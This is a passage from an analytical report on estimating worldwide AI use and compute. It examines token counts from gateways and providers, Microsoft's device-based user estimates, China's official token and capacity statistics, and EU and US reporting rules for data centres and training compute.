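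Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated a total of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers, or about 440 trillion a day. Epoch AI quoted that figure in May, before ByteDance's announcement and the Chinese count for June. Totals are growing about tenfold a year, so an estimate only three months old would be too low by a factor of 1.8. The two figures are therefore compatible, but they probably rely on some of the same announcements, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

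The range applies only to tokens processed, counted under each provider's own rules for caching and media. The same total implies output of about 27 trillion tokens a day if there are 25 input tokens for each output token, and 375 trillion if there are three. This spread is too wide to estimate how much text AI models generate or how much computing power they use to generate it.

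## Samples of users: gateways, device data and surveys

Published token counts leave out every provider that publishes nothing. A sample of users can cover those providers too, because the people in it may use any service. Scaling a sample up takes one division:

total = observed amount ÷ share observed.

If a gateway handles 4 trillion tokens a day and that is 0.5% of the world's use, the world uses 800 trillion tokens a day. The gateway can count its own tokens exactly, but someone has to estimate its share, and any error in that estimate carries over to the total. If the share is 0.4%, the total is 1,000 trillion, and if it is 0.6%, the total is about 670 trillion. An error of 0.1 percentage points would hardly matter if the gateway carried half of all traffic.

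### What reweighting can repair

Samples rarely match the population. Suppose an analyst has records for 1,000 computer owners, 800 of them under 40. Half of the younger owners and a tenth of the older ones use AI, which makes 420 users, or 42%. If only half of the country is under 40, the analyst can weight each group by its true size:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

Weighting a sample by country, device or type of user corrects only for differences that someone has measured. Suppose a sample includes only computer owners and, after weighting by age, shows that 30% use AI. If half the people in each age group own no computer, and they are half as likely to use AI as owners are, the true figure is 22.5%. Correcting the estimate takes separate data on people without computers.

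### OpenRouter

The gateway OpenRouter offers more than 300 models from over 60 providers. *State of AI* analyses more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached about a third of the tokens by late 2025. The share from Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

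To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and replies through a Google text classifier, which read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. This sample included only customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. These customers may also prefer cheap models, so the study's finding that roleplay and storytelling made up over half of open-weight use may not hold for everyone else. The study located customers by billing address, which puts all of a multinational's use in one country.

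The study calls OpenRouter a representative lens on the use of language models, but its limitations section says the data exclude company use, locally run models and closed internal systems. More than 80% of the tokens were in English, which the study attributes partly to the many software developers among OpenRouter's customers.

OpenRouter is also small compared with the largest providers, though it has grown very fast. In late November 2025 it passed 1 trillion tokens a day, *State of AI* reports, when OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion. Its investor CapitalG put it at over 25 trillion a week in May 2026, or 3.6 trillion a day:

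| | OpenRouter, trillion tokens a day | Google's API, trillion tokens a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 3.6 | 27 | 13% |
| September–October 2026 | 23 | 46 | 50% |

Applying the ratio measured in May to OpenRouter's autumn volume would have put Google's API at about 170 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times Google's own figure. Scaling up from OpenRouter therefore requires a new estimate of its share each time, which can only be calculated if the total is already known.

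Even the comparison with Google is easy to get wrong, because Google's API traffic is only part of its total. *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year*, from another investor, Menlo Ventures, puts OpenRouter at about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a year and calls this 15–30% of all of Google's. That volume, 4.1 trillion a day, is 15% of Google's API traffic in May 2026 and about 30% in late 2025, but only 4% of the 103 trillion a day that Google processed across all its products.

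### Why OpenRouter's rankings are not market shares

A company that uses only one developer's models has little reason to use a gateway, and people who use the ChatGPT or Gemini app don't go through one. Suppose developer D sells 98 units directly and 2 through a gateway, while developer E sells 5 directly and 5 through the gateway. E then has 71% of the gateway's traffic but 9% of the market.

News reports often ignore this difference. Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports that Chinese models had beaten American ones on OpenRouter for 13 weeks in a row, and presents this as first place in the world. It also reports that China uses over 140 trillion tokens a day. OpenRouter's entire traffic in May was about a fortieth of that, so its ranking is weak evidence of which models people use in China or worldwide.

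Cheap models also have a larger share of tokens than of spending. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that Chinese open-weight models passed 50% of OpenRouter's use after March 2026, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) puts their share above half by mid-April, but counts only the nine largest vendors. It also reports that some vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If one group of models had half the tokens and the rest cost 10 to 30 times as much per token, that group would account for 3–9% of spending.

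One table in *State of AI* covers only open-weight models, though this isn't in the title, so it omits nearly everything OpenAI sells. It lists 14.4 trillion tokens for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 1.65 trillion for OpenAI, which could mislead a reader even about OpenRouter's own traffic.

The log is better evidence of how developers choose when many models are equally easy to reach, and of what they actually pay. A promotion can still distort this evidence. Programming often accounted for over 80% of the tokens going to xAI's models until late November 2025, when free access through some consumer apps brought in other kinds of use.

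### Microsoft's device data

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. Its raw material is the diagnostic data that Windows computers send back to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which works as follows for an invented country:

1. **Count AI users on Windows.** Microsoft looks for visits to 19 listed services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. It ignores anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, since such people may do most of their browsing elsewhere. In the invented country, 40% of the remaining users visit a listed service.
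2. **Allow for people who refuse to send data.** If a smaller share of users send data than the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's result with the world's. Suppose 30% send data here against 60% globally, and the world's AI share is 20%. Each figure gets half the weight, and the result is 30%.
3. **Allow for people without a computer.** Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the market to get all PCs and tablets, then divides by the working-age population. It rescales the ratio so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. With 45 devices per 100 people, a minimum of 5 and a 90th percentile of 85, the factor is 0.55. The share of people using AI on a computer is 30% × 0.55 = 16.5%.
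4. **Add phones.** Microsoft multiplies by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, replacing unusually high ratios with the regional average. At a ratio of 1.2, 19.8% of people use AI on a phone.
5. **Remove people counted on both.** Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes a person no more or less likely to use it on a phone. The overlap is then 16.5% × 19.8% = 3.3%, and the final share is 16.5 + 19.8 − 3.3 = 33%.

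Multiplying by the working-age population gives the number of users.

Several of these steps could introduce large errors. The blending in step 2 pulls countries with unusual AI use towards the world average, and its effect is largest in parts of Europe, where many people refuse to send data. The rescaling in step 3 turned 45 devices per 100 people into 55%, but this is not strictly a share of people because some own two devices. Step 4 works only if people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their browsing.

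Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone, and say this could make the result slightly too high. The error could be larger than that. In the example, the final share would be 28% instead of 33% if half of the computer users also used AI on a phone, and 19.8% if all of them did.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure also excludes AI features built into other software, which lowers the estimate. Countries with too little data get a regional average, so Nigeria, Ghana and Niger all have 8.71% in the 2025 paper.

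Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 15.1% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, 16.3% in the second half and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that the share reached 18.8% in the second quarter, with 28.8% in the richer "global north" and 16.2% in the "global south". The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 73.3%. The world has about 5.3 billion people of working age, so 18.8% is roughly 1 billion users.

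The growth rate is probably more reliable than the number of users. If the phone adjustment made both 2026 figures a fifth too high, the rise of about 6% between the two quarters would be unchanged. This holds only while the biases stay the same, and a shift from computers to phones would change them.

### China's 700 million users

China is the hardest test of Microsoft's method because the official count there differs from Microsoft's estimate. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) regularly surveys internet use nationwide. CNNIC's *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026) counts 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Global Times (2026) reports that there were more than 700 million by the end of June 2026, over half of the population.

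Microsoft estimated that 16.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). That is about 160 million people, roughly a quarter of the number of users CNNIC counted for December 2025.

Age differences cannot explain the gap. CNNIC counts internet users aged six and over, but only 31 million of those aged 60 and over had used AI. China has about 204 million internet users under 20. Subtracting all of them and the 31 million older users from the 602 million would still leave about 370 million.

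The devices and services that Microsoft observes explain more of it. Almost all Chinese internet users go online by phone, while only about a third use a desktop computer and about a third a laptop. Microsoft has limited data from China, and its published list of 19 services does not include ByteDance's Doubao app. Doubao's reported 200 million daily users exceed Microsoft's estimate for all AI services in the country. Unless that report is badly wrong, Microsoft's figure for China is much too low.

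Microsoft's trend for China also looks doubtful. Misra and colleagues put China at 20% in 2025, after DeepSeek's new model brought in many users. A fall to 16.4% by early 2026 is hard to reconcile with CNNIC's finding that the number of users more than doubled during 2025.

CNNIC's count could still overstate regular use, because for older people it counts those who "have used" AI, which would include someone who tried a chatbot once. Question wording can affect the result more than sample size. If 20 of every 100 people used AI this week, another 10 used it earlier this month and another 15 tried it once last year, a survey could correctly report 20%, 30% or 45%, depending on the question. Random sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people is only about 3 percentage points either way.

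American and European figures need the same care. Misra and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey, published in March 2024, which found that 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026) gives Microsoft's newer estimates of AI use in several countries.

| Place and date | Share using AI | Of whom | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
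| United States, early 2024 | 23% | Adults | Ever used ChatGPT (survey) |
| United States, Q2 2026 | 33.0% | Aged 15–64 | Used a listed service in the quarter (device data) |
| Germany, Q2 2026 | 32.3% | Aged 15–64 | The same |
| France, Q2 2026 | 49.6% | Aged 15–64 | The same |
| China, Q1 2026 | 16.4% | Aged 15–64 | The same |
| China, June 2026 | Over 50% | Whole population | Generative AI user (official survey) |

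The two American figures differ in age range, services and time window, so the 10-point gap between them does not measure growth in use. In the Pew survey, only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT. If they were 22% of adults, about 28% of younger adults had tried it, so leaving out the older group would raise the published figure by about 5 points.

Microsoft's data put the share of people who use AI in China at about half the American share, but comparing CNNIC's survey with Microsoft's American figure puts China well ahead. Only a survey with the same questions in both countries could show which share is higher. CNNIC's count is better evidence of the number of users in China, because it covers phones and is consistent with the size of Doubao's user base. Replacing Microsoft's 160 million Chinese users with 700 million raises the world total from about 1.0 billion to about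 1.5 billion.

### Why users of different services cannot be added

Adding up the published user counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and other services would count many people more than once. For two services, the number of people who use at least one is

users of A + users of B − users of both.

Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, service A has 40 million monthly users and service B has 25 million. The total number of people using either service could be anywhere from 40 million, if everyone who uses B also uses A, to 65 million, if nobody uses both. The two companies' counts alone cannot narrow this range. If use of one service were independent of use of the other, as Microsoft assumes for phones and computers, 10 million people would use both and the total would be 55 million. But people who like one chatbot are probably more likely to try another, so the overlap is probably larger.

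A survey can supply the missing number. Suppose that 2,000 people answer, of whom 800 use A, 500 use B and 350 use both. Then 70% of B's users also use A, so the overlap is 70% of 25 million, or 17.5 million, and the total is

40 + 25 − 17.5 = 47.5 million.

If the survey includes 500 users of B, the 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which changes the total by only 1 million either way. A modest survey therefore narrows the range for the total from 25 million to about 2 million, if people answer accurately and the sample is sound.

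With three services, the formula needs the overlap of each pair and the number of people who use all three, and it soon becomes unwieldy. It is easier to divide A's users by A's share of all users. In the same survey, 800 of the 950 people who use at least one service use A, or 84%, and dividing A's 40 million by that share gives 47.5 million again. This is the formula for scaling up a sample, and it works for any number of services. If people forget to mention the small services they use, A's share looks too large and the total comes out too low.

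The survey and the companies must also count the same thing. A company may report weekly users while the survey covers the past month. Companies usually count accounts, so a person with separate home and work accounts appears twice.

Services can differ even more in whom they count as a user. Google's AI summaries in Search have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, including many people who only searched for something and saw a summary. Surveys may miss people who don't think of seeing a summary as using AI.

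### From people to tokens and compute

The three kinds of sample support different totals:

| | People | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Only the gateway's own accounts | Exact for its traffic, but no reliable world total | Rough figures for open-weight models |
| Device data | National shares, weak where phones dominate or data are scarce | None | None |
| Survey | National totals and overlap between services | Very rough | None |

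Multiplying the number of users by a survey's average tokens per user can give a very inaccurate total, because a few heavy users can account for most of the tokens. Suppose a billion people use 10,000 tokens a day each, which makes 10 trillion. Another million use 24 million each, the average that Thompson reports for Meta's employees, and add 24 trillion. A random survey of 1,000 AI users has a 37% chance of including none of these heavy users, and the estimate is then 10 trillion instead of 34 trillion. If the survey includes two, the estimate is about 58 trillion. Few people know how many tokens they use, so their answers would also be unreliable.

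The world totals suggest that real use is at least this uneven. Dividing 0.7 to 1.5 quadrillion tokens a day by 1.0 to 1.5 billion users gives between about 470,000 and 1.5 million tokens per person a day. Someone who exchanges ten messages of 2,000 tokens each with a chatbot in a day uses 20,000. Agents that reread long contexts and software that runs unattended probably make up much of the difference. The number of users could therefore level off while token use keeps growing.

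For open-weight models, whose size is public, an analyst can estimate compute from a gateway's token counts. A model uses about two FLOP per token for each active parameter, so processing a trillion tokens with a model that has 32 billion active parameters takes about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP. About 1,200 H100s could process them in a day at 30% utilisation. Cached input would reduce the number of chips needed, while long outputs would increase it because they lower utilisation.

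## Compulsory reports to governments

A government can order firms to report figures that they would not publish voluntarily. China publishes official figures for its AI computing capacity and for the tokens its people and firms use. Its compulsory annual survey may be the source of the capacity figures, but the survey's forms contain no question about tokens.

### China's annual survey

The National Data Administration's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) sets out the rules for the survey that the agency runs under China's Statistics Law. Firms in telecoms, software and IT services must answer if they work on data technologies such as AI or cloud computing, earn at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year from their main business, and spend at least 10% of that on developing data technology. Firms in other industries must answer if they earn at least 100 million yuan and run their own computing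 centre, data centre or private cloud. The survey also covers the large enterprises owned by the central government, some banks, data exchanges, national laboratories and provincial governments.

The rules combine a full count of some groups with a survey of "key" units, meaning the respondents that matter most to the total. Answers for each calendar year are due by the following 28 February. The law forbids false or late answers, and officials may not reveal any firm's figures. The penalties are small for a large technology company. The National Bureau of Statistics' *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026) quotes fines of up to 100,000 yuan for firms that refuse or misreport, and up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) in serious cases.

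Officials who collect the forms compare the answers with earlier periods and query large changes. Eight of the twelve forms also have arithmetic rules for the entries, but these do little to catch errors in computing capacity. On the form for state-owned enterprises, one rule requires capacity, in trillions of operations per second, to be at least as large as the percentage of servers built for AI. The two quantities are unrelated, and almost any answer would pass. The form for service firms has no rule about capacity. The form for firms in other industries has no question about capacity, although such a firm can qualify for the survey by owning a computing centre.

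The National Data Resource Survey Working Group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）* reports about 14,400 valid responses to the 2024 survey. They came from 5,911 data technology firms, 8,067 firms that use data, 101 central state-owned enterprises and a few hundred public bodies and associations. The working group says it used stratified sampling, which meant dividing firms by size, sampling each group at random and weighting the answers by the number of firms in the group. If 50 of 1,000 medium-sized firms answered, for example, each would count as 20. The working group used these weights to estimate how much data firms produce and store. This method seems inconsistent with rules that select firms by revenue and importance, because a firm chosen for its importance should represent only itself.

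### Where the token counts come from

The survey forms date from January 2025 and are valid until January 2028. Service firms use them to report how many large models they have and how many times a week customers use them, but not how many tokens the models process. Yet Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) attributes the national total for 2025 to the survey report. The agency may have added a question later, or the report may include figures from elsewhere. The second explanation has a precedent in the report for 2024, where a footnote credits the national total for computing capacity to the website of a government summit, while a chart credits the survey.

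The daily token counts probably come from separate monitoring. Xinhua attributes them to "separate data from the administration", and Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports that an official blue book cited the agency's "monitoring data". However, Liu and Liu (2026), in *指数级增长 2025年我国词元调用量约21100万亿*, present the daily counts for 2025 as part of the survey report. None of these accounts explains which platforms the agency monitors or whether it counts cached tokens. Zhang (2026), reporting a speech by the agency's head, adds that no independent data were available to verify the figures.

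A count from monitoring can grow simply because the monitoring reaches more platforms. At the end of 2025, China's national system for tracking computing resources could observe 857,000 PFLOPS of capacity (one PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second), according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) reports that the country had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI capacity at the time, so the system covered about 54% of it if both figures use the same number format. If token monitoring started at 54% coverage and became complete, the count would rise by 85% with no change in AI use.

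### Testing the count for 2025

The agency's daily counts can be checked against its annual total, because both cover the same tokens. China used just over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025 and 100 trillion a day at the end. TechNode reported that daily use had passed 30 trillion by the end of June.

Straight lines between these points give an average of 15.5 trillion a day in the first half of the year and 65 trillion in the second:

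(181 × 15.5) + (184 × 65) ≈ 14,800 trillion.

The sum is 14.8 quadrillion, and the official total of 21.1 quadrillion is 43% higher. If use grew at a steady percentage rate within each half, it would stay low for longer before rising, and the gap would be wider because the sum would be only 12.2 quadrillion.

The official total of 21.1 quadrillion is technically possible. If use never fell during the year, the total could have been as high as 23.8 quadrillion, with 30 trillion a day throughout the first half and 100 trillion a day throughout the second. But if the first half followed the straight line, the second half would have to average 99 trillion a day to reach the official total. Use would have had to triple in the first days of July and then stay flat until December, which is implausible for a market growing this fast.

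One of the data points could be wrong instead. If we draw straight lines between the points, the daily figures add up to the annual total if use in June was 65 trillion a day, twice the official figure, or if use in December was 169 trillion a day, more than the agency reported for the following March. More likely, the annual total covers more platforms than the daily counts did when officials announced them. In that case, dividing the annual total by 365 doesn't give a figure comparable with the daily counts.

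Most of these tokens never passed through a public cloud. Securities Times reported 1,944 trillion tokens for China's public clouds in 2025, which is 9% of the official total. The rest presumably comes from developers' own apps and from models that firms run on their own machines. The latter are especially hard to monitor.

### From 140 trillion to 500 trillion in three months

The figures for 2026 are even less consistent. The agency reported over 140 trillion tokens a day in late March. Two research institutes under the industry ministry gave figures for June. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) put use at about 500 trillion a day, according to ITHome's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026). The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) put it at over 175 trillion, according to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026).

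| Date | National Data Administration | CAICT | CCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 | | |
| Early 2025 | Over 1 | | |
| June 2025 | Over 30 | | |
| December 2025 | 100 | About 125 (implied) | |
| March 2026 | Over 140 | | |
| June 2026 | | About 500 | Over 175 |

(Trillion tokens a day.)

CAICT's figure for December 2025 follows from its statement that use in June was nearly four times as high. The agency's own December figure is lower, at 100 trillion, so CAICT seems to have a separate series with wider coverage. Comparing the agency's March figure with CAICT's June figure therefore mixes two sources and makes growth look much faster than either source implies. The mixed series rises by a factor of 3.6 in three months, after rising only 40% in the previous three. CAICT's series rises nearly fourfold over six months.

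ByteDance's count is another reason to doubt that use jumped so fast. The company reported 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models in June 2026, after more than tenfold growth in a year. If that growth was steady, the figure for March was about 100 trillion. All other providers in China would then have grown from 40 trillion a day in March to 320 trillion in June, an eightfold increase in three months. A change in what the national count covers seems more likely.

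ByteDance's count is also hard to reconcile with CCID's figure, because ByteDance's models alone would exceed the 175 trillion that CCID gives for the whole country. Nobody would normally describe 500 trillion as "over 175 trillion", though the phrase technically allows it. CCID probably leaves out some use inside companies' own apps or relies on an older count. CAICT's figure is easier to reconcile with ByteDance's, which would be 36% of it.

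Still, CAICT gives no method for its figure. The figure appears alongside a report on public-cloud services, for which CAICT measured speed, delay, price and how often requests succeed, but these measurements do not produce a national total. State television also reported that average daily use had passed 500 trillion tokens. Wallstreetcn's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* reproduces the announcement, which gives no statistical source.

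A forecast by China Telecom's research institute doesn't settle the matter either. UDN's *大陸Token用量將暴增* (2026) reports that the institute expects China to use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, or 274 trillion a day. If use grew steadily from 125 to 500 trillion a day in the first half of the year, China had already used 49 quadrillion by the end of June. That would leave 51 quadrillion for the second half, or 277 trillion a day, so daily use would have to fall by almost half. The reported growth figures are also inconsistent, because the forecast puts use in 2030 at more than 350 times the 2026 level, or growth of about 4.3-fold a year, but UDN gives the annual growth rate as nearly twelvefold.

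Old figures also stay in circulation for months. Xinhua was still quoting 140 trillion in August, and the blue book repeated it in November. In the same month, Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) described the 500 trillion from June as the latest data. Someone who dated each figure by when it was published could conclude that use had fallen or stopped growing.

The doubt about China's count affects the world total, because China's 500 trillion was the largest component of that total. Replacing it with ByteDance's 180 trillion, the least that China could plausibly have used, lowers the bottom of the range for June 2026 from 0.7 to about 0.4 quadrillion tokens a day. The true figure for China should be well above that minimum, since ByteDance has large competitors.

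### China's official computing capacity

Official capacity figures are more consistent than the token counts. China had 788 EFLOPS of AI capacity in June 2025, according to the Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177% in a year. Raising 788 by 177% gives 2,183, so the two figures belong to the same series. The 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 lies between them. Caijing's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026) gives 2,450 EFLOPS for the end of July 2026.

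Comparing these figures with Epoch AI's depends on the number format. Officials state that the figures for December 2025 and June 2026 refer to 16-bit numbers, for which one H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second. It manages only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations. Converted to H100e, the official figures come to:

| Date | Official figure, EFLOPS | If 16-bit, million H100e | If 8-bit, million H100e | If 32-bit, million H100e |
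|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 24 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 37 |

The 32-bit column cannot be right, since it would give China as much AI compute as Epoch AI's sales data imply for the whole world. Electricity use rules it out too. Caijing reports that China's internet data services used over 60 TWh in 2026 up to mid-September. If that covers eight months, the average load was about 10 GW, while the column's 33 million H100s would need 47 GW for their IT equipment alone. If the official capacity for June was measured at 16 bits, it would need 3 to 5 GW, depending on whether the chips are as efficient as H100s or as those in Huawei's Horinger data centre, and that would fit within the sector's total.

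Epoch AI estimated from official sales that Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding its range of 300,000 to 1.6 million for smuggled chips gives 1.3 to 2.6 million. The official figure falls inside that range, at 1.6 million H100e, if it measures 16-bit performance. If it measures 8-bit performance, it is equivalent to only 0.8 million, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate without smuggled chips. It would also be too low if operators had reported the doubled 16-bit rates that chip designers advertise for sparse calculations, in which half of the numbers are zero.

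This agreement is encouraging because the official figure does not depend on Nvidia's revenue or estimates of smuggling. But it doesn't show that Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is right. The extra 600,000 H100e in the official figure could equally be chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, which Epoch AI's sales database does not cover, or chips that data centres bought before 2022. The totals also differ in scope, since the official one covers machines in China, whoever owns them, while Epoch AI's covers machines that Chinese companies own in any country.

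Older official figures use a different number format. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives China's total computing capacity in 2024 as 280 EFLOPS at 32 bits, and the survey report for that year puts the AI part at 90 EFLOPS. The change of format can explain most or all of the apparent ninefold growth in six months, from this 90 to the 788 for June 2025, as an H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 32.

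Xinhua also reports that China's computing facilities had a utilisation rate of 71.4% in June 2026. This may be the share of racks in use. It is unlikely to be the share of peak arithmetic that the chips achieved, which is more often 30–40%. Multiplying 2,185 EFLOPS by 71.4% would therefore overstate the compute that China used, perhaps by a factor of two.

China's 2.2 million H100e could possibly handle CAICT's figure of 500 trillion tokens a day, but with less capacity to spare than the same check shows for the world as a whole. Epoch AI's calculation for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips implies 660 to 1,800 trillion input and output tokens a day for each million H100e, with a model of about a trillion parameters. Most of China's chips are less suited to this work. If they process 2.7 times fewer tokens per H100e, which is the gap between Blackwell and other chips in Epoch AI's index for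 agents, 2.2 million H100e could handle about 540 to 1,500 trillion a day. CAICT's figure would then take between a third and nine-tenths of China's AI capacity, though smaller models and cached input would lower that share considerably.

### The European database

The European Union requires anyone who owns or operates a data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report on it to a European database, under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

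The threshold is low enough to cover nearly all AI compute, since 500 kilowatts would run only about 345 H100s. Operators report electricity and water use, installed IT power, waste heat, renewable energy and some measures of server capacity, storage and data traffic, but not how many AI chips they have. The European Commission publishes totals and averages for countries and for the EU, and keeps the figures for single sites confidential. An analyst can use the database to replace an assumed load with reported consumption, but still has to estimate how much of the electricity goes to AI.

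Compulsory reports can still be incomplete. Suppose that 1,000 data centres are required to report, and the 400 that do have a combined 2 GW of IT power. Scaling up by the number of sites gives an estimate of 5 GW. If the sites that failed to report are on average half as large, the true total is 3.5 GW. Scaling up large and small sites separately removes this error as long as the missing sites resemble the reporting ones of the same size.

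### Reports that the United States proposed

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on their largest training runs and computing clusters. The training threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A cluster would count if its machines had network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second in AI training.

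The threshold did not specify a number format, which affects who would have to report. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits and about 100,000 at 16 bits. A cluster of 81,000 H100e, the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, would be above the threshold at 8 bits and below it at 16 bits. A company could also stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several clusters, so the reports would have supported a list of the largest clusters but not a national total.

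The proposal carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. Separate rules would make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but these concern individual customers more than totals.

Electricity statistics could fill part of the gap. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Energy Department, already requires utilities to report their sales, but only by broad class of customer. Most data centres are counted as commercial customers, along with offices and shops. Separating them requires a survey of the data centres themselves, and even that would measure all computing unless it included questions about AI equipment.

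The EIA's attempt to survey cryptocurrency miners shows that legal authority may not be enough to collect data. In early 2024, the agency used an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public consultation to order miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. A survey of data centres could meet the same resistance if an agency tried to rush it.

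### Why a few full reports can be enough

A survey that collects reports only from firms above a certain size is called a cut-off survey. The statistician adds up the reports and estimates the rest:

total = reported amount + estimated remainder.

If the reports are accurate, the only error in the total comes from estimating the compute they don't cover. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so exact reports from them would leave less than 30% to estimate. An error of 20% in that remainder would change the world total by less than 6%.

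A random sample of firms can miss the largest ones, just as a survey of users can miss the heaviest users. A cut-off survey avoids this risk by asking all of the largest firms. Suppose a market has 1,000 firms, of which 10 have 9 units of compute each and the other 990 share 10 units. Asking just the 10 large firms finds 90 of the 100 units. If the statistician then guesses 5 or 15 units for the other 990 firms, the total is wrong by only 5%.

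Statisticians often estimate the remainder from something they know about every firm, such as revenue. If the small firms have a tenth of the large firms' revenue, they might also have a tenth of the compute. This estimate is too low if small firms need more compute per dollar of revenue, as young AI developers may. The Chinese survey's cut-off could similarly miss a new developer that rents thousands of chips before it earns 20 million yuan. The EU's threshold is better for measuring compute because it is based on power, which limits how many chips a site can run.

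Rented chips can be counted twice in these reports too. In China, laboratories report owned and rented capacity separately, which helps prevent this, but central state-owned enterprises and service firms report a single figure. State-owned groups report for their subsidiaries and identify them in a separate answer, so officials can avoid counting a subsidiary again if it also reports on its own.

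Non-response is most damaging when it comes from one of the largest firms. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it alone refused to report, the part left to estimate would rise from less than 30% to about 55% of the total, and a 20% error in that part would change the total by 11%. Using the average of the other four hyperscalers would underestimate Google's compute, since it owns the most. A common alternative is to take the missing firm's last report and apply the growth rate of the firms that reported. In 2026 that would probably still have been too low for Google, because its TPU purchases sped up while the industry's overall growth slowed.

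## Adding up one customer's use across several providers

A survey of providers shows how much compute each one supplies. Some rules instead depend on a single customer's total compute use across all providers, which no provider can calculate from its own records. Large customers such as Anthropic often use several providers for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What one provider can work out from its bills

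The compute a customer has used is again peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips. A provider knows some of these terms much better than others:

| Term | What billing records show | What the provider has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Exact | Whether they all worked on the same job |
| Peak FLOP per second | The chip model, which has a published rate | The number format (8-bit numbers double the 16-bit rate) |
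| Active seconds | Hours rented | How long the chips sat idle |
| Utilisation | Nothing | A typical value, often 30–40% |

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate the "theoretical compute budget." A provider can improve on it by reading the chips' built-in counters, which record how many instructions the chips execute. Even then, the result is only an upper limit for any one training run, because the provider can't tell which operations belonged to that run.

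Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. With 16-bit numbers, each chip peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation the total is

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If four providers each supply one customer with 2,500 chips, each provider calculates about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer's total is about three times that threshold, but each provider's part is below it.

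The FLOP estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. A provider that assumed 52% utilisation would put its quarter of the customer's use at the threshold, and one that assumed 8-bit numbers would put it well above. If each provider chose its own values, the sum would mix four conventions. They would do better to exchange chip-hours for each chip model, which come straight from their bills, and convert the sum to FLOP once. In the example, the sum is 21.6 million H100-hours.

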